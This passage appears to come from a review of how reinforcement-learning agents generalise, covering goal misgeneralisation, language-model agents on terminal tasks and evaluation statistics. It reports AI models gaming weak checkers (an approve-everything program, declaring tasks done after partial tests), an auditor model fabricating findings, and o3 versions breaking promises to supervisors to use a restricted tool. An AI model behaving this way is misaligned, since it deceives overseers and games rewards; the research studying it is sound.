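The general preference for shape is the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. Brown and Young attribute this preference to a known tendency of image-processing networks, but the earlier agents used such networks too. Image resolution may explain part of the difference. Brown and Young drew each square 16 pixels wide, while the earlier agents saw mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares in an image 64 pixels wide, so each square in the largest mazes was under three pixels wide. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the lines in those images vanished about half the time.

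Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds, although it had received no reward for either for 3 million steps.

The order of training made little difference unless the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained on a red cross alone. This is probably because an agent already chasing red things collects red crosses from the start, so it has little to gain from learning about crosses. Agents trained on the red cross first usually continued to value crosses.

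Return often dropped when the goal changed and then quickly recovered, but in some cases it didn't drop, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. A smooth reward curve could therefore easily be mistaken for evidence that the agent had mastered the new goal, when it may have learned very little about it.

### Predicting preferences with latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's prediction method replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. They call it latent policy gradients. It works as follows:

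1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. The entries for the object's own colour and shape are 1 and the others are 0.
2. Describe the agent by ten latent variables, w. The value of an object to the agent is v = φ · Sw. The table S controls how quickly agents learn to value each feature, and how far training on one feature affects the value of another.
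3. Turn values into behaviour. With objects A and B in the maze, the probability of reaching A first is e^v(A) / (e^v(A) + e^v(B) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. Simulate training. Give all ten variables the same starting value, then adjust them in 100 small steps to increase P + τh(P). Here P is the probability of reaching the training goal, and h(P) measures how uncertain the outcome is. The second term stops the goal's value from growing without limit.
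5. For a second stage, repeat the simulation with the new goal, starting from where the first stage ended.
6. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, and adjust S, τ and the starting value to reduce the error.

The last step fits 57 numbers, which are the same for all agents. The method can then predict an agent's choices from a description of its training alone.

Without distractors, the simulated training settles when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. For example, suppose that value is 2, all variables start at 0, agents learn every feature equally fast, and no feature affects another. Training on a red diamond raises red and diamond to 1 each. After that, a red cross is already worth 1, so the second stage only needs to add 1 more, split between red and cross.

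| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cross, then blue diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even this simplified version reproduces the main findings that old preferences persist, that a repeated feature becomes stronger and limits learning of the new one, and that training order matters only when the goals overlap. In the fitted model, agents learn crosses fastest, at a rate of 8.9, followed by red at 4.5, diamonds at 3.5 and black at 1.6. These rates fit the different preferences of the agents trained on a red cross and those trained on a red diamond.

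The next table compares the method with simpler ones. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between observed and predicted choices, which is 0 for a perfect prediction.

| Method | Held-out training histories | Two-stage agents, fitted on one-stage agents | Agents with distractors, fitted on agents without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
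| Same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The method picked the more popular object in 87.7% of pairs that weren't near-ties when fitted to all the data, and in 77.3% when it used only the last stage. The first figure falls to 79.0% when the comparison excludes episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The error on held-out histories is almost the same as on the full data (0.151), so overfitting is a minor concern. No method that gives each object a fixed score could get an error below 0.092 on the full data, and this method achieves almost four fifths of the possible reduction from blind guessing to that limit.

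An agent's earlier training matters, but accounting for its order adds little accuracy. One reason may be that only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors had goals that shared exactly one feature. Brown and Young also suggest that their model doesn't fully capture the effects of order.

The method extended from one training stage to two, and from mazes without distractors to mazes with them, but these are new arrangements of familiar parts. Brown and Young used one kind of maze, one network design and one algorithm, and never more than two stages. They also trained only one agent per history, so some of the remaining error may be the kind of seed-to-seed variation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found. The method also requires listing all the relevant features in advance, which nobody could do for an open-ended world.

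### Does "wrong goal" add anything to "failed generalisation"?

Langosco and colleagues argue that the distinction between losing capability and pursuing the wrong goal matters, because the two failures have different causes and carry different risks. When they changed the contrast of the CoinRun screen, the agent simply became less capable. An incapable agent can only cause accidents, whereas one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

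They also propose a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path: a mixture of policies that each aim at some goal, and a mixture of fixed rules that react to what is in front of the agent. If the test reward is low and the goal-based mixture explains the path better, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, the test put the probability of goal-directedness at 0.9999 for paths to the wrong place and 0.07 for paths that began with random wandering. But the researchers constructed these paths themselves to imitate the two failures, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

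*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) objects that the known examples conclusively show only a pattern of behaviour, and that the agent may have no goal and just be following a poor heuristic. In realistic settings, the wrong goal often comes with a loss of competence, which further blurs the distinction between the two. The review also answers this objection by arguing that if a capable system acts as though it had the wrong goal, the practical problem is the same whatever is going on inside.

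*Misgeneralization as a misnomer* objects to the word "misgeneralization" because it covers two different failures. A system might care about making people happy but later do so in a horrifying way. Or it might never have cared about this, and have made people happy only as a by-product of pursuing other goals. The CoinRun agent is closer to the second case, because its habit of running right generalised well and it had only ever collected coins as a by-product.

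By 2023, researchers could also study an agent's internal activity, so the review's claim that they can only observe behaviour was too strong. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer of the maze network tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the agent towards a chosen spot. The network therefore contains something that works like a target, though Mini and colleagues conclude that it has several goals whose influence depends on the maze.

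Describing an agent as having a goal is useful to the extent that it predicts what the agent will do in a new world. By that standard, Brown and Young's consistent scores are good evidence that such descriptions are useful. The maze agent is a harder case, because "wants cheese" and "wants the corner" each fail to predict its behaviour in many mazes. Brown and Young's agents also ignored most objects, so their results are partly about what agents fail to pursue.

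If the problem is failed generalisation, the natural approach is to measure return across more configurations and train on a wider range of them. An agent could also recognise unfamiliar situations and ask an expert for help, which *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) explores in CoinRun. That may be difficult when the coin has moved, because only its position is unfamiliar.

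Return alone isn't enough to detect a wrong goal, because an agent that falls into lava and one that reaches the end without the coin both score 0. The tester has to record where the agent goes and how efficiently it gets there, in configurations where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour, and compare the results with what would happen by accident. This method can only distinguish between goals that someone has already thought of. The CoinRun agent's behaviour was consistent with both "reach the end wall" and "keep moving right" until the researchers let it walk through the wall.

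## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the agents so far began with random weights and learned everything from reward. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text and code, and often after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate recorded solutions. Its reward curve therefore starts at the level of performance these earlier stages produced.

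### Tools, terminals and games

In a terminal task, the model receives an instruction, such as to repair a broken web server, and writes a command. A program runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated computer, and returns the output. The model keeps writing commands until it signals that the task is finished. A checker, usually a set of automatic tests, then inspects the result and sets the reward. Tool-use tasks are similar, but the model calls functions that read or change a database, for example to find an order and refund it. In a game, the model reads a description of the current state and writes a move.

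For a language-model agent, a configuration consists of the files or database, the tools, the interface, the rules and the checker. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) had to convert 78,000 recorded solutions because the interfaces differed. The original accepted several commands at once, while theirs accepted one per turn.

The checker, which scores the agent's work, matters most for interpreting a reward curve. An Atari game has one scoring rule, but each terminal task has its own tests, often written by another language model. An agent trained on thousands of tasks is therefore trained on thousands of reward functions, any of which may contain mistakes.

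A common training algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which resembles PPO but has no critic. The model attempts each task several times, and

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the successful attempts, including useless steps. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Kinetix's learnability rule avoids such tasks.

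### What the model knew before the first reward

Yao and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that averaged 5.7 out of 100 on four outside benchmarks of terminal tasks. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average to 12.5, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 19.4. About half of the improvement therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, which a reward curve would not show because it begins with reinforcement learning.

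The reinforcement learning itself was short, with only 400 updates. Each was based on eight attempts at each of 32 tasks, with at most 16 turns per attempt, which gives a maximum of about 1.6 million commands. Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, trained a PPO agent from scratch for 20 billion steps to reach 71% of the maximum return. A shell command does much more than a single move in a game, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but 1.6 million commands would hardly be enough for an untrained network to learn even the basics of using a shell.

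Yao and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning mainly teaches habits that span several turns, such as inspecting files before changing them, and that the skills needed for individual commands come from earlier training stages. To test this, they had another language model, GPT-5.4, record which of 60 skills appeared in attempts at 589 benchmark tasks. Skills that occurred together before reinforcement learning still tended to do so afterwards, with a correlation of 0.83. The combination of skills used for each task changed much more, with a correlation of 0.27. This second figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much two runs of an unchanged model would differ, since the model chooses its commands partly at random.

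They also found that twelve measures of behaviour predicted success better than the list of skills did. Given one solved and one unsolved task, the solved one could be identified 74% of the time from the behavioural measures and about 55% of the time from the skills, which is barely better than guessing. One of the two best predictors was whether the model inspected its work before finishing. Rewarding this directly made the model inspect its work more often but did not improve its overall performance, while penalising repeated commands did help.

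Earlier training also affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. One model was fine-tuned on 13,600 recordings that covered few skills, and another on the same number that covered many. The two had similar benchmark scores before reinforcement learning, but the second scored much higher afterwards.

Prior knowledge can also mislead a model. In *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), coding agents built 36 small worlds, with separate code for the rules, for what the agent can observe and for how the world is described. In eight of the worlds, the descriptions deliberately contradict the rules, so that poison might restore health and water reduce it. A model has to experiment to learn these rules. Across all 36 worlds, seven language models earned between 12% and 49% of the available reward.

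Pretraining also makes it harder to be sure that a test task is new to the model. An experimenter can keep a task out of reinforcement learning, but the pretraining data may already include something very similar from the web.

### How far the training transfers

Yao and colleagues sorted about 3,500 generated terminal tasks into eight domains and held some out for testing. They trained separate models on eight, six, four and two domains. The two-domain model trained on about 800 tasks in debugging and systems administration. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks solved.

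| Domain | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on two domains | Trained on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging (in both training sets) | 43.5 | 52.2 | 54.3 |
| Systems (in both training sets) | 26.2 | 46.4 | 52.4 |
| Building software | 34.4 | 45.9 | 42.6 |
| Data | 29.2 | 47.7 | 56.9 |
| Graphs | 28.1 | 53.1 | 68.8 |
| Numerical | 45.5 | 57.6 | 69.7 |
| Security | 21.9 | 46.9 | 40.6 |
| Text | 44.4 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
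| All held-out tasks | 32.3 | 49.2 | 53.9 |

The two-domain model improved in all six of the domains it hadn't trained in. Measured against the eight-domain model, its transfer loss is about 16 points for graphs and 12 for numerical tasks, with no loss in security. Part of the loss may reflect less practice, because the eight-domain model had about four times as many training tasks. Models trained on four and six domains did about as well overall as the one trained on eight. Some individual figures are uncertain. The percentages for text are consistent with a set of only nine tasks, in which case the 11-point gain represents a single task.

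This is good evidence of transfer between subjects, but the held-out tasks came from the same generated collection as the training tasks and shared their interface and style of checker. Reinforcement learning on all eight domains added 21.6 points on the held-out tasks, while the full training recipe added only 6.9 points on the four outside benchmarks. Poor transfer may not explain the whole difference, because the outside tasks are also harder.

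Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a far more varied training set for *Agent-World*, with 1,978 environments that each have a database gathered from the web and tools for using it. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 40,000 recorded solutions, then trained them with GRPO on 5,000 generated tasks. The reward curves rose clearly for both the 8-billion and the 14-billion-parameter model. The table shows the smaller model's scores on parts of three outside benchmarks, with the best score by any of four large proprietary models as a rough guide to what is attainable.

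| Outside test | Original Qwen3-8B | Agent-World-8B | Best proprietary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service (τ²-Bench) | 34.0 | 72.8 | 90.4 |
| Airline customer service (τ²-Bench) | 26.5 | 40.0 | 72.7 |
| Web search (BFCL V4) | 7.0 | 47.0 | 92.0 |
| "Non-live" function calls (BFCL V4) | 90.2 | 83.3 | 90.7 |
| PostgreSQL databases (MCP-Mark) | 4.8 | 19.1 | 81.0 |
| GitHub (MCP-Mark) | 0.0 | 4.4 | 47.8 |
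| Notion (MCP-Mark) | 0.0 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| Browser control (MCP-Mark) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 40.0 |

The reward curves don't show how uneven these results are. The model improved greatly at retail service and web search, got worse at one kind of function call, and still failed almost every task involving GitHub, Notion or a browser. The 14-billion-parameter model had exactly the same scores on those three tests. Many of these tasks are solvable, since the proprietary models solve them, but those models are probably far larger and so aren't matched reference agents.

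Dong and colleagues also report that performance rises with the number of training environments. The average over four tests went from 18.4 with no environments to 38.5 with all 1,978, with smaller gains after 500. Two details weaken this result. The four tests exclude the three where the model stayed near 4%. Also, 18.4 is the original Qwen3-8B's average, so the rise seems to include the effect of supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning.

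The system then uses a language model to examine the trained model's failures in a separate set of environments, and generates new training tasks for the environments where the model is weakest. After two rounds, the larger model's PostgreSQL score rose from 29.5 to 38.1. Judging this method requires the outside benchmarks, because an environment that supplies training tasks is no longer held out.

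In *AutoEnv*, Zhang and colleagues also studied learning across environments, but without reinforcement learning. They compared eight methods that rewrite an agent's prompt or program code and leave the model's weights unchanged. Methods that gained about 8 points on a set of six worlds gained only about 3 when applied to all 36. Choosing a different method for each world worked considerably better. These results suggest that a method's success in a few worlds poorly predicts its success across many, though the size of the drop depends on which six worlds are used.

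In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Rosu and Wang trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. In training, written instructions produced those behaviours. The trained investigator also coped with models whose hidden behaviours came from fine-tuning, using a different interface. It took three attempts to find a reward that worked. With the first two, the investigator learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

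### When the checker is wrong

A faulty checker can reward bad work or reject good work, and Yao and colleagues found many examples of both. In one task, the model had to replace a broken program for comparing software version numbers. The old program approved every comparison, and the checker tested only whether the new program agreed with it. The model detected this, wrote a program that approves everything and received full reward. In another task, the instructions gave a formula whose correct result was 0.664799. The model calculated this value but received no reward, because the checker's reference value was 0.664815.

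A reward curve can rise without any gain in the intended skill if incorrect work is rewarded by mistake. Rejecting correct work lowers the curve and trains the model to avoid such work.

To find out how common such faults are, the researchers had GPT-5.4 read the instructions, setup and checker for each task in TMax, a collection of about 14,400 generated terminal tasks. It judged 35.8% of the tasks to be sound, and found that in 40.4% the checker was so weak that a model could pass without doing the task. In two other collections, TermiGen and TerminalTraj, it judged 10.1% and 3.3% of tasks to be sound.

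Because these judgements came from one model, GPT-5.4, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 120 of the TMax tasks without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. Claude agreed on 94 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 had labelled faulty, but on only six of the 15 it had labelled sound. The tasks that passed the filter may therefore still include many faulty ones.

The researchers also removed tasks that GPT-5.4 failed in both of two attempts, leaving the set of about 3,500. A model trained on these tasks averaged 19.4 on the outside benchmarks, compared with 17.7 for one trained on 3,500 random TMax tasks. Both started at 12.5, so the model trained on the filtered set improved about a third more. Better checkers may not account for all of this difference, because the filter also removed tasks that were too hard to teach the model anything, and the higher score comes from the full recipe, which includes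 the penalty for repeated commands.

A wider comparison used models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and two outside benchmarks. Training on the filtered set, which had under 30% of TMax's tasks, produced larger gains than training on the full collection, by an average of 106% on one benchmark and 30% on the other. The researchers took the full collection's scores from its creators' report and didn't rerun the training.

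An earlier experiment with TermiGen shows more directly how a reward curve can mislead. It gave partial credit:

reward = 0.5 × share of tests passed + 0.5 if all tests pass

Passing eight out of ten tests, for example, earns a reward of 0.4. When training started from a model fine-tuned on few skills, the training reward and the score on evaluation tasks of the same kind both rose, but scores on the outside benchmarks fell. The model had apparently learned to satisfy some of the tests and then declare the task finished.

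The evaluation tasks presumably failed to reveal this because they rewarded the same habit. Held-out tasks can expose a model that has memorised its training tasks, but not a flaw present in both sets of tasks. When the researchers started from a model fine-tuned on many skills and changed nothing else, the outside scores rose. The researchers suggest that a model that can solve the tasks properly is less likely to take shortcuts.

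Models can also find such loopholes in games. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models trained on four games with deliberate flaws often learned to exploit those flaws without being instructed to.

### Seeking reward in every environment

Exploiting one weak checker is a trick for a single task. A more general strategy is to work out what the grader (the automated process that scores the model's output) is likely to reward, and then do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this strategy reward-seeking and measures it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

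Like running right in CoinRun, reward-seeking can earn the same training reward as the intended behaviour, but moving a coin won't expose it. When a grader correctly rewards what the designers want, a model that seeks reward also does what they want, so

J(reward-seeking policy, c) = J(intended policy, c) in every configuration c with a correct grader

as long as the model predicts the grader correctly. Højmark and colleagues therefore argue that widening the range of training tasks may not remove reward-seeking.

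Simply telling the model that its grader wants something unusual is an unreliable test, because a capable model may recognise the test and behave accordingly. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs through further training. They fine-tuned one copy on invented articles and textbooks which stated that graders reward a certain behaviour while users or the developer prefer the opposite. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure as

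grader gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it − rate when the preferences are reversed

One study tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when documents say the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when documents say the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
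|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version usually kept its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Testing it only under that condition would have made it look more honest than the early version.

In 14 coding tests, the researchers also varied the grader's preferences on harmless matters of style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. The later versions again sided more with the grader on average, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the developer, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever the documents said.

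Two checks suggest that the measure works. For models trained to please one particular party, the measure correctly identified that party on short programming tasks. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The o3 results come from a single training run and from versions that OpenAI hadn't yet given safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves.

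In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They report that experiments with different models and training pipelines supported it.

The post *Physics of RL* applies similar thinking to reward-seeking. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and it uses a toy model to show how. In each environment,

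expected reward = p × R + (1 − p) × L

where p is the probability that the model reasons about reward in a given attempt, R is its average reward when it does, and L is its average reward when it doesn't. If R is larger than L, training raises p. But training also improves L, as the model picks up skills specific to that environment, and this can close the gap before p has risen much.

The variety of training environments affects which of these happens first. Suppose the training budget is 1,000 attempts. With one environment, the model can practise the skills specific to it in up to 1,000 attempts. With 100 environments, it can practise each set of specific skills in at most 10, but what it learns about predicting graders in one environment may help in all the others. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for it to become dominant.

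This result depends on two assumptions, that reasoning about reward helps from the start and that it transfers better than other skills. The post presents the model as an aid to thinking whose details shouldn't be taken too seriously. The argument also applies to any strategy that is useful everywhere, including ones that designers want, such as not repeating a command that has just failed. Varied training would not obviously favour reward-seeking over careful problem-solving if the checkers were perfect. But when checkers are weak, as in TMax, a model that looks for what the checker accepts can get more reward than one that does the task as instructed.

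Success across many varied tasks is good evidence against memorisation and narrow tricks, because these would fail on some of the tasks. It is much weaker evidence that a language model is trying to do what the user wants, since a model that seeks reward could succeed on the same tasks. The difference may appear only when the grader is absent, mistaken or rewards something the user doesn't want. In one example selected by Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

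## Tests that say more than the reward curve

A reward curve can look the same for an agent that generalises, one that has memorised its levels and one that pursues the wrong goal. Telling these agents apart takes several tests, and their order matters. For example, a drop in score in a new world is hard to interpret without first running a reference agent there to see what score is attainable.

| Step | What it detects | What it misses | Cost |
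|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the policy | Scores that mix several versions of an agent | Everything about new worlds | Almost nothing |
| 2. List the features that may vary | Features that nobody has tested yet | Features that nobody has thought of | A generator with adjustable settings |
| 3. Test every trained agent in every configuration | Changes that lower the score | Whether the new world is just harder | Many test episodes |
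| 4. Add reference agents | How much of a drop is poor transfer | Weaknesses that the reference agents share | At least one training run per configuration |
| 5. Score the worst cases | Failures behind a good average | Failures outside the sampled range | Often thousands of test worlds |
| 6. Probe behaviour | Shortcuts, wrong goals and missing skills | Explanations that nobody has thought to test | Purpose-built worlds and researchers' time |

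### Deciding exactly what to test

Freezing a policy means saving the network's weights at one point in training and testing only that version. Keshari found eleven Procgen codebases that test on held-out levels. Six of them report a running average of test episodes collected while training continues, so their scores mix results from several versions of the policy. Keshari didn't measure how much this changes the scores.

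An agent's policy depends on both its weights and the rule for picking actions. In Miner, the same weights did much better or worse than random play depending on which rule the tester used, so that rule has to stay fixed too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, says that a test protocol should state whether the agent may use demonstrations, update its memory or change its weights. Otherwise readers can't tell zero-shot generalisation from fast adaptation.

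The conclusions a test can support depend on which features differ between training and testing. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot tested in new episodes with the same kitchen, objects and camera position. This test doesn't show that the robot can cope with a different kitchen. In a survival world, the relevant features might include map size, food, enemies, colours and starting equipment. For a language-model agent, they would include the tools, the interface and the checker.

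Testing every combination of features becomes impractical as the number of features grows, but testing every pair is often manageable. Ten features, each with one normal and one altered value, give 1,024 combinations. Changing one feature at a time takes only 11 configurations, including the normal one, and adding every pair of changes brings the total to 56. These tests would reveal that an agent can handle scarce food and many enemies separately but not together, though they would miss failures that occur only when at least three features change at once.

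### The agent-by-configuration table

The most useful result is a table with a row for each trained agent and a column for each test configuration. The made-up example below shows average returns on newly generated maps in a survival world.

| Agent trained with | Normal world | Half the food | Twice the enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal settings | 80 | 50 | 62 |
| Half the food | 74 | 55 | 48 |
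| Twice the enemies | 78 | 41 | 70 |
| No training (random play) | 5 | 3 | 2 |

In the top row, halving the food lowers the normal agent's score by 30 points, and doubling the enemies lowers it by 18. Its transfer loss, measured against the agent trained in each of those worlds, is 5 points with half the food and 8 with twice the enemies. The normal agent therefore has more to learn about enemies than about scarcity, which the top row alone does not show.

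The table also shows that the agent trained with half the food has a transfer loss of 22 points in the world with twice the enemies, so practice with scarce food doesn't prepare an agent for enemies. Without the random-play scores in the bottom row, a low score such as 4 might look like a small success. Measuring random play takes only minutes, according to Keshari.

If an agent trained elsewhere beats the one trained in the test world, as happened in Crafter, the best score in the column is the better reference. The table should also have columns for worlds in which no agent has trained, such as one with both half the food and twice the enemies, to test whether training on single changes prepares agents for combinations.

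With k configurations and s random seeds, a full table takes k × s training runs and k² × s sets of test episodes. Ten configurations and five seeds would need 50 training runs and 500 sets of tests. If each run took just under an hour, as 100 million steps do in the rebuilt Atari games, the training would occupy one graphics processor for about two days. Researchers who have already trained an agent for each variant of a world, as in ForageWorld, only need to run the tests.

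### When the average favours the wrong agent

Suppose policy A scores 0.9 in nine configurations and 0 in the tenth, while policy B scores 0.78 in all ten.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Average of the worst two | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Worst configuration | 0 | 0.78 |

A has the higher average, but B does better in the worst case. The average also weights all ten configurations equally, as if the agent will meet each one equally often. If the difficult tenth configuration makes up a share q of the worlds the agent meets, A averages 0.9 × (1 − q), which falls below B's 0.78 once q exceeds about 13%. A small error in estimating q can therefore reverse the choice.

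Judging an agent by its single worst score can be too strict, especially if the world that produced it is very rare or failure there does little harm. A compromise is to average the scores over the worst share of cases, which statisticians call conditional value at risk. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends this measure for agents under attack by programs trained to make them fail. It tests each agent against as many as 1,296 attackers of a single type, because an attacker that works against one agent often fails against another. Which worlds are difficult probably also varies between agents, so a fixed list of difficult worlds may miss a particular agent's weaknesses.

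In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) looked for the levels where each agent did worst. They generated 10,000 random solvable levels and ran the agent ten times on each. They then reran it on its worst levels and reported only the new results.

The second run is necessary because bad luck alone can make some levels look difficult. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every level and attempts each of 10,000 levels ten times. On its worst 100 levels, it would succeed in about 43% of attempts. In a second run on those same levels, it would succeed in about 80%.

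Rutherford and colleagues compared training methods in a simulated robot navigation task and found similar average success over all the levels. On the worst levels, agents did clearly better if they had practised on levels they solved only some of the time. In Minigrid, most methods also performed similarly on a set of hand-designed mazes but differed on the worst random ones.

This procedure depends on removing impossible levels, which would otherwise fill the worst group. Removing them is easy in a maze, where a program can check whether a path exists. Survival worlds usually have no equivalent check, so ranking configurations by transfer loss makes more sense than ranking them by raw score.

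### What a perfect record proves

An agent that passes every test may still fail in some configurations that the tester didn't draw. If it fails in a share f of all configurations, the chance that n random ones all go well is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance drops to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The exact bound is 13.9% after 20 successes and 5.8% after 50. The agent has to pass about 300 tests in a row to bound the failure share at 1%, and about 300,000 to bound it at one in 100,000.

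If some tests fail, the tester can use the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the largest failure share reasonably compatible with the results. In 50 tests, one failure raises the bound from 5.8% to about 9.1%. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this method to certify frozen policies and stresses that every test episode must be an independent draw. Ten episodes in each of five arenas therefore don't count as 50 random configurations.

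If episodes are partly random, an agent that succeeds once in a configuration may fail there another time. The bound then applies to the share of episodes that fail, when each episode uses a newly drawn configuration.

The bound also holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) accordingly defines performance as an average over a stated range of objects, lighting, positions and other conditions. Suppose an agent passes 300 tests in worlds with normal amounts of food and is then placed in a different mix of worlds. If no configuration is more than five times as common in the new mix, the agent's failure rate there is at most 5 × 1%, or 5%. If the new mix includes worlds with much less food than any in the test, the 300 successes give no bound on failures in those worlds.

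### Seeds, intervals and interquartile means

Researchers need to test a frozen agent in many worlds before making claims about it, and they need to test many agents before making claims about a training method. The random seed affects an agent's initial weights and experience, so agents trained in the same way can turn out very differently. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote" for this reason.

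A confidence interval shows how uncertain the average over seeds is. If n trained agents have an average score m and a standard deviation s, the usual 95% interval is

m ± t × s / √n

where t depends on n. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points. With three agents, t is 4.30 and the interval extends 25 points either side of the average. With ten agents it extends 7 points, and with thirty about 4.

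This formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which they often don't. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default. With ten scores, for example, a program draws ten at random, allowing repeats, and takes the average. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. The bootstrap can't make up for having too few agents, though. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) reports that bootstrap intervals are too narrow with only three runs.

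Rare failures are the hardest problem. Patterson and colleagues describe a simple task in which about 5% of the agents trained with DQN did extremely badly. With ten runs, there is about a 60% chance that none of the agents fails this way (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). In that case the average is too high and the interval too narrow. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and say that even 30 may not be enough.

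A confidence interval shows the uncertainty in the agents' average performance, so its width shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows. A tolerance interval estimates the range that contains, say, 90% of individual agents, and it stays wide if the agents really differ. Someone who plans to train one agent and use it will usually learn more from the tolerance interval.

The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends it because a few extreme runs affect it less, so researchers need fewer runs to compare methods. But it can hide failures. If eight agents score 0, 10, 80, 82, 84, 86, 88 and 90, their ordinary mean is 65 and their interquartile mean is 83, even though two of them failed. The interquartile mean can be useful for comparing algorithms on familiar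 tasks, but it leaves out the failures that matter when judging whether an agent is ready for a new world.

A large table of comparisons also produces false alarms. If 100 comparisons each have a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't there, an average of five will. There are standard statistical corrections, but they work properly only if the researcher chooses the comparisons in advance. Keshari found that changing the random seed used to draw test levels, or the statistical test, could change one of the study's conclusions.

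### How tuning spoils a test

When a researcher picks the agent with the highest test score, that score tends to overestimate the agent's true pass rate. Suppose a researcher saves 20 versions of an agent, each of which would pass 70% of all possible configurations, and tests each on 50. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 should score about 82%, even though it would still pass only about 70% of new configurations.

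The same thing happens when researchers tune a training method. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023), the best settings found for Acrobot, a task in which an agent swings up a jointed arm, did more than four times worse on new seeds than on the seeds used for tuning. The paper recommends tuning on several seeds and testing on others.

A generalisation test therefore needs three sets of configurations. The researcher trains the agent on the first, uses the second to make every choice, and leaves the third unused until the end. If the researcher repairs an agent after it fails the final test and then repeats that test, the third set also becomes a tuning set, and the 3/n bound no longer applies. New configurations solve this problem, and a procedural generator can supply them easily as long as the important features are adjustable.

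### Tests of single abilities

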